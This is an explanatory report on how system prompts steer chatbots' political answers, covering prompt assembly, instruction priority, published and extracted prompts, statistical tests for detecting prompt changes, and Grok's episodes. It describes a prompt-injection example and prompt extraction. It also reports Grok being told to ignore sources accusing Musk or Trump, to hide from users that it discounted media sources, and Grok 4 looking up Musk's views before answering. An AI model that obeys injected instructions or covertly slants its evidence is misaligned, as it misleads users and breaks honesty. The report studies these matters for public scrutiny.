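# System prompts and the political behaviour of deployed chatbots

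## What a system prompt is and how it steers a deployed chatbot

A system prompt is a set of written instructions for the language model behind a chatbot. The chatbot's operator places it before the user's messages in every conversation, and the user normally never sees it. Companies use system prompts to give a chatbot its name and manner, describe the tools it can use, and set rules on subjects such as medicine, copyright and politics. Because the prompt is ordinary prose, a company can rewrite it in minutes and change what a chatbot tells millions of people without changing the model. These edits can also go wrong. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions after a prompt change that xAI called unauthorised.

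The deployed prompt is the text that a live product sends to its model. Some companies release a copy, called a published prompt. An extracted prompt is a copy that outsiders obtain, usually by getting the chatbot to repeat its instructions. The press often calls this a leak. Either kind of copy may differ from the deployed prompt.

### What the model receives

A language model retains nothing between replies. Each time a user presses "send", the company's software puts together one long text, and the model continues it. In OpenAI's (2025) format guide for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, this text opens with the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff (the date after which it has no reliable knowledge from training) and today's date. The operator's instructions and a list of tools come next, followed by the conversation so far and the new question. If the model outputs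 a web search request, the software runs the search, adds the results at the end and sends everything through again. Fetching pages during a conversation is called retrieval. The text ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the answer starts there.

A consumer app adds more text. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page on which the company publishes one model's prompts, has a slot near the end where software fills in the date and time. It also lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send during a conversation, for instance when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags something. One, for long conversations, is added to the end of the user's own message. The software developer Simon Willison asked another Claude model about a rule that he could not find in its published prompt, as he describes in *Claude’s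 new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The model replied that its instructions also held separate blocks on memory, past chats, web search and citations, depending on which features were switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *System prompts* page confirms that chats with web search turned on use versions that the company does not publish.

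An invented case makes the assembly easier to picture. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 16-year-olds should have the vote.

| Part, in order | Who supplies it | Content in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company | "You are a helpful assistant. Search the web for current events. On contested political questions, describe the main positions and give no opinion." |
| Inserted values | The company's software | Today's date; a knowledge cutoff six months earlier |
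| Earlier conversation | The user and the model | A question about which countries let 16-year-olds vote, and a reply naming Austria and Brazil |
| Question | The user | "Should 16-year-olds have the vote?" |
| Reminder | The company's software | A note that the question concerns elections |
| Retrieved pages | The search tool | A news report on a voting-age bill; a study of turnout among young Austrians |

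A model that follows this prompt would set out the case about work and taxes, then the case about maturity, and stop there. Suppose the company replaces the last sentence of the system prompt with "On contested political questions, say which position the evidence favours and argue for it." With every other row unchanged, the same model might now open with "Yes" and rely on the Austrian turnout figures. The user sees only the question and the answer, so they cannot tell whether the "Yes" came from the model's training, the two articles or the new sentence in the system prompt.

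### Why models follow this text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, but it doesn't learn to follow instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The paper then describes what developers do next. They show the model prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to answer questions. Between 1,000 and 13,000 such pairs have been enough for models to follow instructions they had not seen before. People then rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those ranked highly. These steps are part of post-training, the training that follows the first stage. A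 system prompt works because the model's habit of following instructions extends to the text the company puts at the start of the conversation.

Instructions can clash, so developers also set an order of priority. In OpenAI's format the order, from highest to lowest, is system messages, developer messages, user messages, the model's own earlier output and tool results. (OpenAI's "system" message holds the identity and the dates, and what most people call a system prompt goes in the "developer" message.) *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a user asks for a basketball score and a page in the search results contains an instruction to email the user's chat history to a stranger. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should report the score and ignore the instruction. In the same way, a chatbot may use a newspaper article on the voting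 age to inform its answer, but it should not follow instructions in the article about what to say.

The political consequences depend on which rules developers and users can override. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to obey developers and users except in certain categories of harmful request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults, and developers and users can override only the defaults. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaches of law. Objectivity is a default, so an outside firm that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model may explicitly instruct it to take a political point of view. For ChatGPT, its own product, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity. That promise is users'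 only protection against a slanted instruction from OpenAI, because the company is at the top of the order of priority.

Obedience is also a learned tendency, and it can fail. OpenAI warns developers that describing an output format in the prompt influences the model's output but doesn't guarantee that format. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models struggled to follow complicated constraints, particularly in long dialogues. Anthropic's reminder for long conversations addresses this problem.

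Their own experiment tested how the placement of a fact about the user affects a model's output. They gave six commercial models 50 descriptions of people, among them "liberal" and "conservative", either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and then asked the models to describe various groups. All six models showed more bias when the description was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider for larger models. A researcher who pastes a company's political instruction into an ordinary chat message may therefore fail to reproduce its effect in the product.

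### Other ways to steer the same model

A company that wants different political answers has several tools besides the prompt. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it changes | Speed and cost | How to undo it | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learns from | Many months; very expensive | Train again | Very low; companies describe their filters in general terms |
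| Post-training | The model's habits in answering | Weeks to months; expensive | Go back to an older version and lose its other improvements | Low; some companies publish their aims, few their data |
| System prompt | Instructions in each conversation | Minutes; nearly free | Put the old text back | Partial, through published and extracted copies |
| Retrieval | The pages in front of the model | Hours to days for a change of source list or ranking | Restore the old settings | Partial, where answers cite their pages |
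| Classifiers | Which requests reach the model, or which model answers | Weeks to build; quick to adjust | Loosen or switch off | Low; the user may see only a refusal |
| Output filters | The answer after the model has written it | Hours for a word list; longer for a trained filter | Remove the filter | Low, unless text vanishes on screen |

Changing a model through its training data is slow. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data for gpt-oss. That data ended in June 2024, fourteen months before the models came out. Post-training is faster but still imprecise. OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and OpenAI admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the spec.

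Companies can change a system prompt quickly. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", as quoted by Neumann and colleagues. They also reproduce edits that xAI made to its public copy of Grok's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, some of which changed lines about politically incorrect claims.

Anthropic changed its prompt for Claude Opus 5 just as quickly during an election season. The company has published versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026, and the published rules on what the model should tell voters changed twice while its name stayed the same. The October version, dated four days before the US midterm elections, added rules for questions about candidates and parties, including one against answering a voting question by pointing users to the party or candidate associated with their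 ideology. Ten days later, Anthropic added a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote, which lets Claude name a candidate who fits the views a user has described. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which includes a sister model's prompt dated 1 September, has neither passage.

System prompts are easy to edit, but developers rarely report testing them systematically, according to Neumann and colleagues. A new model, by contrast, goes through broad evaluation before release. A prompt also controls a chatbot less strictly than a classifier or filter does. Whatever the prompt contains, a classifier can block a question before the model sees it or send it elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, warns Opus 5 in its prompt that some questions meant for the more capable Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead, in under 5 percent of sessions on average. With so many layers, an outside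 observer usually cannot tell which one produced a given answer, as Timoneda points out. The system prompt is the only layer that a lay reader can read, if someone obtains a copy.

### Why the app and the API can give different answers

Besides its app, a company usually offers an API, which lets developers send text to the model from their own programs. The API normally leaves out the system prompt used in the company's consumer app. Anthropic states on its *System prompts* page that updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the API. In the invented case above, a developer who sent the app user's question through the API would therefore send it without the rule about contested politics, unless the developer wrote one.

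Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the app's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. That result concerns safety and does not show how far political answers shift. API calls can also include text added by the company. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, found that GPT-5 knew the current date through the API, evidently from a hidden prompt.

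When another firm builds an app on the API, it adds its own instructions to those of the model's developer, and each may be unable to see what the other wrote. Neumann and colleagues conclude that in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know all the instructions behind a reply. Researchers studying political behaviour therefore have to choose between testing through the API and testing in the app. Using the API comes closer to isolating the model, but the results may not reflect the product that the public uses. Testing in the app captures that product but mixes the effects of the prompt with those of everything else around the model.

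### What a political instruction can change

Political instructions can change four things about a model's answer, using the voting-age question as an example. An instruction to prefer official statistics to newspaper commentary changes which sources the model uses. An instruction to treat a lower voting age as good for turnout changes what the model asserts. An instruction to be blunt and mock weak arguments changes the tone. The sentence swapped in the invented case changes whether the model engages, meaning whether it takes a position rather than refusing or only listing views.

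A system prompt can influence what a chatbot asserts without ordering it to take a side. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 includes a short account of how US export controls led the company to suspend two of its models in June 2026. The events fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, so without a web search its only source is this account, written by a company involved in the events. However, Anthropic also tells the model to treat the controls like any other current political topic, giving a fair account and no personal opinion, and to look for newer information when it can search.

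A chatbot can treat users unequally by choosing whom to answer, so engagement needs to be considered separately from stance, the position an answer takes. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking their question. On abortion, Claude took a position 35 percent of the time for strongly conservative users and almost never for anyone else, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Averaging the positions taken would hide Claude's uneven engagement, and Gemma took no positions to average. The study tested whole systems, so it does not show that a system prompt caused either system's behaviour.

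In practice the four overlap. A rule about sources will often change what the model asserts, and an instruction to be blunt may push it into taking a side. But they leave different evidence and have gone wrong in different ways. The following sections explain how outsiders learn what a system prompt contains, then cover each of the four in turn.

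## How outsiders learn what a system prompt says and when it changes

Outsiders can read a system prompt if the company publishes it or if someone gets the chatbot to repeat it. Otherwise, they can ask the chatbot the same questions at intervals and test whether its answers have changed.

Most AI companies do not publish their chatbots' system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, credits only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the prompts of their deployed models. It found no published prompts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

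### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and the oldest entries date from July of that year. The Future of Life Institute's list, which ends in June 2026, has 25 dated versions across 13 models, including four versions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The dates let a reader connect a change in Claude's answers with a change in its instructions. Willison noted that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage about insulting users to the prompts of two models already in use. The dated prompts also show the election rules that Anthropic added in the autumn of 2026. To make comparison easier, Willison copied the archive into Git, software that records changes to files. His script runs once a day, and an OpenAI model summarises each change. He does not trust Claude to write the summaries, because text from its own system prompt might affect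 how it assesses the changes.

The archive has large gaps. It leaves out the prompts for Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) and Cowork (its app for office work). Descriptions of Claude's tools were missing in May 2025 and still missing a year later. The published prompts name the six reminders that Anthropic may send during a conversation but do not include their wording.

Even the core prompt that Anthropic publishes is only a sample of those in use. Anthropic's index page used to describe a system prompt that the apps used at the start of every conversation, with no mention of other versions. Anthropic now states there that it publishes one version for each current model, used in "some chats with web search turned off". This gap matters to anyone interested in politics because people who ask about this week's news are likely to have search turned on.

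An anonymous web page, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, may show some of what the unpublished versions contain. It reproduces an extracted prompt with a rule that Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a particular role. The prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 has no such rule. For current officeholders, it tells Claude to give its most recent information, warn that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. Nobody has verified the extracted copy, but one would expect this kind of difference between a version with search and a version without it.

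Gaps like these can also make a change in the published text misleading. The published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 omitted that rule, and a reader who compared the two would have concluded that Anthropic had abandoned the policy. But when Willison asked about the missing rule, Fable 5.1's answer placed it in one of the unpublished blocks. If that answer is right, Anthropic had moved the rule rather than deleted it, and the same could happen to a rule about elections.

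Readers also have to trust Anthropic that the apps use the published text, although they can sometimes check a distinctive passage. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request to the live app, which offered the axolotl in almost the same words.

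### Whether xAI still updates its repository

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025. According to The Decoder (2025), it did so after blaming the "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised edit made in the early hours of 14 May. By that November the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and the feature that explains posts there, as listed by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It also held the text that xAI adds to requests sent through its API, which Anthropic's archive does not cover.

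GitHub records each edit, so outsiders can follow changes as small as a few words. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to search the web for information about its own identity, and Willison noticed that the company later added "even when asked" to the instruction.

The weakness is that someone at xAI has to copy each new prompt into the repository by hand. That same month, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts on lines that had never appeared in the repository. Willison urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

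The repository now appears dormant. xAI's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, lists the last update to the prompts as 18 November 2025, though the company updated three other repositories as recently as 10 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute puts the last update in December 2025 and still describes the releases as regular. GitHub's date is the more direct evidence, but on either date xAI had not updated the prompts in the repository for more than eight months.

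xAI's repository is a useful record of Grok's instructions between May and November 2025, but a poor guide to what Grok receives now. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of extracted prompts, includes one for Grok 4.2. The Grok 4 prompt in xAI's repository begins by identifying the model as Grok 4, so a later model would need a different text. The gap is consistent with Willison's remark in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

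### Copies that outsiders extract

A chatbot can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it receives, like the user's messages. Companies differ in how hard they try to prevent this. In July 2025 Willison found that OpenAI mostly seemed to have stopped trying. Volunteers gather the extracted prompts in public collections. One on GitHub had more than 55,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, when Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* used it as a source.

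Outsiders occasionally learn what a prompt says from a source other than the model. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website exposed the instructions for several characters, including one told to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Because the text came from xAI's site, there was no question of the model having made it up.

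That doubt always applies to text that a model recites, because models can easily write a plausible system prompt. They may also recite only part of the real one. Since old prompts circulate online, a model may repeat one from its training data or a web search. Even an accurate copy goes out of date quickly. A copy of the Opus 5 prompt extracted on 1 November 2026 would have lacked the paragraph on helping people decide how to vote, which Anthropic added eight days later.

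The simplest check is whether separate attempts produce the same text. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison tried several approaches, got the same prompt each time and concluded that it was probably real. Invented text would probably vary between attempts. The check is stronger when different people use different accounts, because one person's earlier messages or settings could influence every copy in the same way.

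Consistent text can still come from somewhere other than the system prompt. In late 2025 a user extracted a document describing Claude Opus 4.5's character and values from the model itself. It was about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. But the Future of Life Institute explains that the company had used the document in training, so the model was reproducing something it had learned. Someone who took it for a system prompt would have misunderstood how Anthropic was steering the model, and might have expected the company to be able to change the model's behaviour in minutes by editing the text.

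A copy can also be compared with the chatbot's behaviour, as in the axolotl test, or with whatever part of the prompt the company has published. In May 2025, for example, outsiders posted a Claude prompt of roughly 24,000 tokens, much of it instructions for web search and other tools that Anthropic's published prompt left out. Readers could compare the overlapping text line by line, and a match there made the rest more credible, since a model that recites one part accurately is probably not inventing the next. But a match could not confirm any particular sentence in the tool instructions, which govern when Claude searches and how it uses what it finds.

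In August 2025, Willison detected GPT-5's hidden API prompt from the model's replies alone. He sent the words "current date" without a system prompt of his own, and the model gave the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his instructions had not replaced the hidden text that supplied the date.

The rest of that text was harder to find out. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a short prompt that included the date, a note that the model was running through an API and a default answer length, called "oververbosity", set at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but he found the same odd name in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 for its current oververbosity, it answered about 3 out of 10. His question did not include the number, so the answer is fairly good evidence for the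 extracted copy, which he suspected was accurate. Nothing in the copy concerns politics, but a researcher who leaves the system prompt empty cannot assume that the model has received no instructions.

It remains unclear whether xAI told Grok 4 Heavy to keep its system prompt secret. In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber to xAI's $300-a-month plan reported that the model would not show its prompt and had answered "Yes" when asked whether the prompt explicitly told it not to. Such an instruction would have been a reversal for xAI. Igor Babuschkin, a member of its staff, had written that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

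Willison passed on the report and then added two updates that cast doubt on it. In the first, he wrote that Grok's prompt apparently contains formatting tags that the app may have failed to display, so the text could have disappeared from the screen unintentionally. A screenshot from another user seemed to confirm this by showing part of a prompt. In the second, he raised the possibility that Heavy, which can search the web, had found the regular Grok 4 prompt there. The refusal therefore did not prove that xAI was hiding anything, and the screenshot may not have shown Heavy's real prompt. The model's "Yes" is weak evidence, because models often agree with leading questions about themselves.

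### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Outsiders who have no copy of the prompt may still be able to detect a change from the chatbot's answers. Reading the answers is not enough, because their wording varies each time and a slanted answer can look reasonable. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) prints two answers about abortion from the same model. With a neutral prompt, the model listed common ground and points of dispute. With a prompt that gave it the role of a member of a conservative Christian community and told it never to mention its faith, it argued for protecting "mothers and unborn children" and making abortion rarer. A user who saw only the second answer would have no obvious reason to suspect a hidden instruction.

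Their method adapts a statistical test by Levin and colleagues, who designed it to find out whether someone had copied a company's secret prompt. Kröger and Barkett use it to compare one chatbot at two different times:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a topic and puts each one to the chatbot several times. These answers form the baseline.
2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
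3. A second program, an embedding model, turns every answer into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch, which gives two mean vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates their cosine similarity: s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|). A value of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction, and lower values mean that the batches differ more.
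5. To find out how low s could fall by chance, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, shuffles them and deals them into two new batches. Many repetitions give a range of similarities to expect if nothing has changed.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the test reports a change.

Suppose an auditor asks five questions about voting rights 20 times each in March and again in April, and the similarity between the two batches is 0.97. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles of the answers between the two months produce a similarity that low, the p-value is 0.004 and the auditor can be fairly confident that the answers have changed. The auditor shuffles the answers to each question separately, so differences between the questions do not distort the result.

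Kröger and Barkett tried the test on changes they made themselves. In one experiment they added a religious outlook to a short neutral prompt. In another they made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political controversy, such as chemtrails or "Pizzagate", and told it to show this only indirectly. The questions dealt with general matters such as economic inequality and surveillance, and never mentioned the theory or controversy. In a third they used the much longer Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository. Each experiment also included pairs of identical prompts, to check for false alarms.

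| Added slant | Model | Changed pairs detected | Unchanged pairs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 22 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 22 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 22 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy or controversy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 38 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy or controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 37 of 38 | 0.99 |
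| Conspiracy or controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 37 of 38 | 0.98 |
| Conservative Christian outlook, in the full Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 13 of 13 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, particularly for the conspiracy prompts, which Kröger and Barkett expected to be harder to detect. The perfect score on Grok 4 is less impressive than it looks because all 37 detections involved the same altered prompt. The researchers wrote the alteration by hand and made it heavy, adding one instruction and rewriting four others, with references to "biblical values" and limited government. Real edits can be much smaller, and the experiment does not show whether the test would detect a single changed sentence in a prompt of that length.

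An auditor also needs a baseline from before the change. Someone who starts collecting answers today cannot detect last month's edit or a slant the chatbot has had since its release.

A positive result doesn't show what changed or in which political direction. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a positive result. In a live app, a new model version, a different search ranking, the day's news or the daily change of date in the prompt could do the same. Kröger and Barkett avoided these complications by collecting both batches at the same time from a fixed model, and they did not follow a public chatbot over time. They suggest adding a separate measure of political leaning to interpret a shift, but they consider the existing measures too costly to run often and perhaps too crude to detect subtle changes.

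Frequent testing produces false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, an auditor who checks 20 unrelated topics on a day when nothing has changed has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces that risk but makes small edits easier to miss.

The test would be most useful alongside a dated archive. If Claude's answers about candidates shifted in the same week that Anthropic published a new prompt, a reader could look for a sentence that might explain the shift and try the model with and without it. If the answers shifted while the published prompt stayed the same, the cause might be an edit to an unpublished version, or a change to the model, the search tool or a filter.

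## Instructions about which sources to trust

Before a chatbot with web search answers a question, it picks search terms, chooses which results to open, weighs pages that disagree and decides which to cite. An instruction about sources can alter any of these steps, which may change the chatbot's conclusion even though the company never specified one.

Suppose a search on the voting-age question returns a newspaper report praising Austria's experience, an official table of turnout by age and forty posts on X calling 16-year-olds too immature to vote. If the company tells the model to prefer official statistics, the model will probably base its answer on the turnout table. If the company tells it to distrust newspapers and represent all parties, it may leave out the report and give more space to the posts. Every sentence in both answers could be accurate and cite a real source.

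Language models favour some sources over others even when no company has instructed them to. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose one article from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models still chose largely by name, so right-leaning stories did well under a left-leaning or centrist label.

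Telling the models not to favour any outlet barely reduced their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. A more specific instruction worked better in a shopping task, where GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent of the time when told to prioritise price. The models were much weaker than today's and did not include Grok, but the contrast suggests that a source rule needs to name what the model should prefer or avoid, as xAI's rules did.

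### The order to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok 3, soon after its release in mid-February 2025, called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation and put Donald Trump first when asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI responded to the death penalty answer by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases.

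That weekend a user asked Grok 3 who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and demanded to see its instructions, as Al-Sibai recounts in *Get Grokked*. The instructions included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." A 23 February post by a user named Wyatt Walls, reproduced by MacRumors (2025), placed this line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

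The line selects sources by their conclusions, regardless of reliability. It would exclude a careful fact-check as well as an anonymous rant. Read literally, it would even exclude an article that mentioned the accusation to rebut it. Grok could still draw on its training, but a user who checked its citations would not see that any pages had been excluded.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who thought the edit would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. The Decoder reports that xAI's review missed the edit before a larger update went live. By the company's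 own account, its checks failed to stop one employee from changing the evidence that Grok used about its owner.

Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the value of leaving prompts open, although the same prompt told Grok never to display it. He said this instruction was only meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. Because he confirmed the line about Musk and Trump, it is better attested than most extracted text.

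The reversal seems to have worked at first. When Nolan put the question to Grok, it answered that Musk did amplify disinformation, and MacRumors found that answers about misinformation named both men again. By 13 April the names had disappeared again. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify, even after rephrased and follow-up questions. The Decoder suspected a deliberate change, which is plausible because the answers were so consistent, but outsiders could not confirm it without a dated prompt from either month.

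### How Grok's lines about the media changed

Early in 2025, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute tested Grok-2 by asking it about the coming German election. Most of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream outlets, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

The prompt used that May for Grok's replies on X described the chatbot as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". It also told Grok to treat its search results as a first pass and not as its own beliefs.

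In June, Musk complained publicly about two of Grok's answers. In one, Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", although the statement was true, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In the other, Grok cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, and Rolling Stone about a conservative account on X. "Your sourcing is terrible," Musk told it, as quoted by Futurism, and he promised an update that week. Stronger wording about the media was added to Grok's system prompt on 6 July.

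| Date in 2025 | Wording | What it asks of the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Do not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | Examine a claim before accepting it | How to examine it, and when deference is reasonable |
| 6 July | "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Discount opinions found in the press | What counts as subjective, and which way the bias runs |
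| 6 July | Find "diverse sources representing all parties" | Search beyond the most prominent pages | Who counts as a party, and how much weight each one gets |
| 11 July | Do not "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Look for original evidence | What to do when the original source is itself partisan |
| Removed 15 July | "You never parrot the crap from context" | Do not simply repeat the surrounding text | Which parts of it are "crap" |

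The May line calls for scepticism, but a model following it could still check a newspaper's claim, find it sound and repeat it. The first July line gives the model part of the conclusion before it checks. That line covers only "subjective viewpoints", but political reporting mixes facts and judgement. The finding about political violence, for instance, combines a count of attacks with judgements about which attackers were right-wing. A model could therefore treat the whole finding as a media viewpoint and discount it.

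The line doesn't specify the direction of the bias either, so the model has to assume one. If it treats most large newspapers as left-leaning, it will correct for bias by moving to the right. A defender of xAI could answer that models already rely on such outlets too readily, and the experiment by Khan and colleagues partly supports this. But the prompt didn't specify how large the correction should be, and it applied the same assumption to every outlet whatever its record. It also told Grok that there was "no need to repeat this to the user", so users would not learn that Grok had discounted these sources.

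Representing all parties is a sensible aim when people disagree about values, as they do over the voting age. On a factual question, it can lead a chatbot to treat having a stake in the answer as having evidence about it. The number of sources repeating a claim may also affect whether a chatbot trusts it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible sources could reverse that preference. Grok searches X, where hundreds of accounts may repeat one claim.

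The wording also changed between models. The early July version applied to current events, subjective claims and statistics. The version Willison extracted from Grok 4 applied to controversial questions that needed a search, and called for a "distribution" of sources representing all parties or stakeholders.

Users soon noticed answers that fitted the new lines. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A single reply can't establish whether the model discounted newspapers as biased and then relied on an advocacy group, which would mean replacing one subjective source with another.

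The New York Times put political questions to Grok using xAI's old prompts, as summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the 16 May prompt, Grok would not name the side that had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more incidents. The July edit had also encouraged politically incorrect claims, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instruction about the media. But the Times found that about a third of the answers had shifted to the left by 11 July, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

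### Testing one line about "mainstream narratives"

An audit of a different Grok feature, X's "Explain this post" button, came closer to isolating the effect of one instruction. The button asks Grok for background on a post. xAI's published prompt for it has four content guidelines, including one to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang that praises someone for stating an unpopular opinion without apology.) None of the guidelines mentions abortion.

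In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran this prompt through xAI's API, with web and X search switched on, for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They made each request five times, and Grok returned three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim pro-choice, neutral or pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 percent opposed it.

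The researchers defined support bias as a difference between two probabilities:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

A value of zero would mean that Grok backed both sides' posts equally often. The estimate was 0.24, or 24 percentage points in favour of pro-life posts, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A matching measure of how often Grok contradicted each side showed a smaller tilt of 0.04 in the same direction.

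They then removed the guidelines one at a time. The "mainstream narratives" line accounted for 0.20 of the support bias (interval 0.11 to 0.28), and without it neither bias was statistically significant. Another guideline, a request for relevant scientific studies, made neutral claims less common without a comparable bias toward one side.

The audit is good evidence that a general instruction about which sources to doubt can slant answers on a subject it never mentions. Its main limits are that it covers one topic and uses posts from a dataset compiled in 2016. The guideline also combines scepticism about prevailing accounts with the word "based", which concerns attitude more than evidence, and the audit did not test them separately. The slant may have arisen because Grok treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative and looked for material against it.

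### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own, although no line in its known prompt told it to.

The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict?" and requested a one-word answer. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* describes his video, which shows the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" while Grok works. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

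Willison paid for an account and got the same behaviour on his first attempt, as he reported in *Grok* (2025). In its visible reasoning, Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for his posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". It wrote that his views "could provide context, given his influence" and answered "Israel". Reasoning text does not always show accurately how a model reaches an answer, but Willison could see the searches themselves, which returned 10 web pages and 19 posts.

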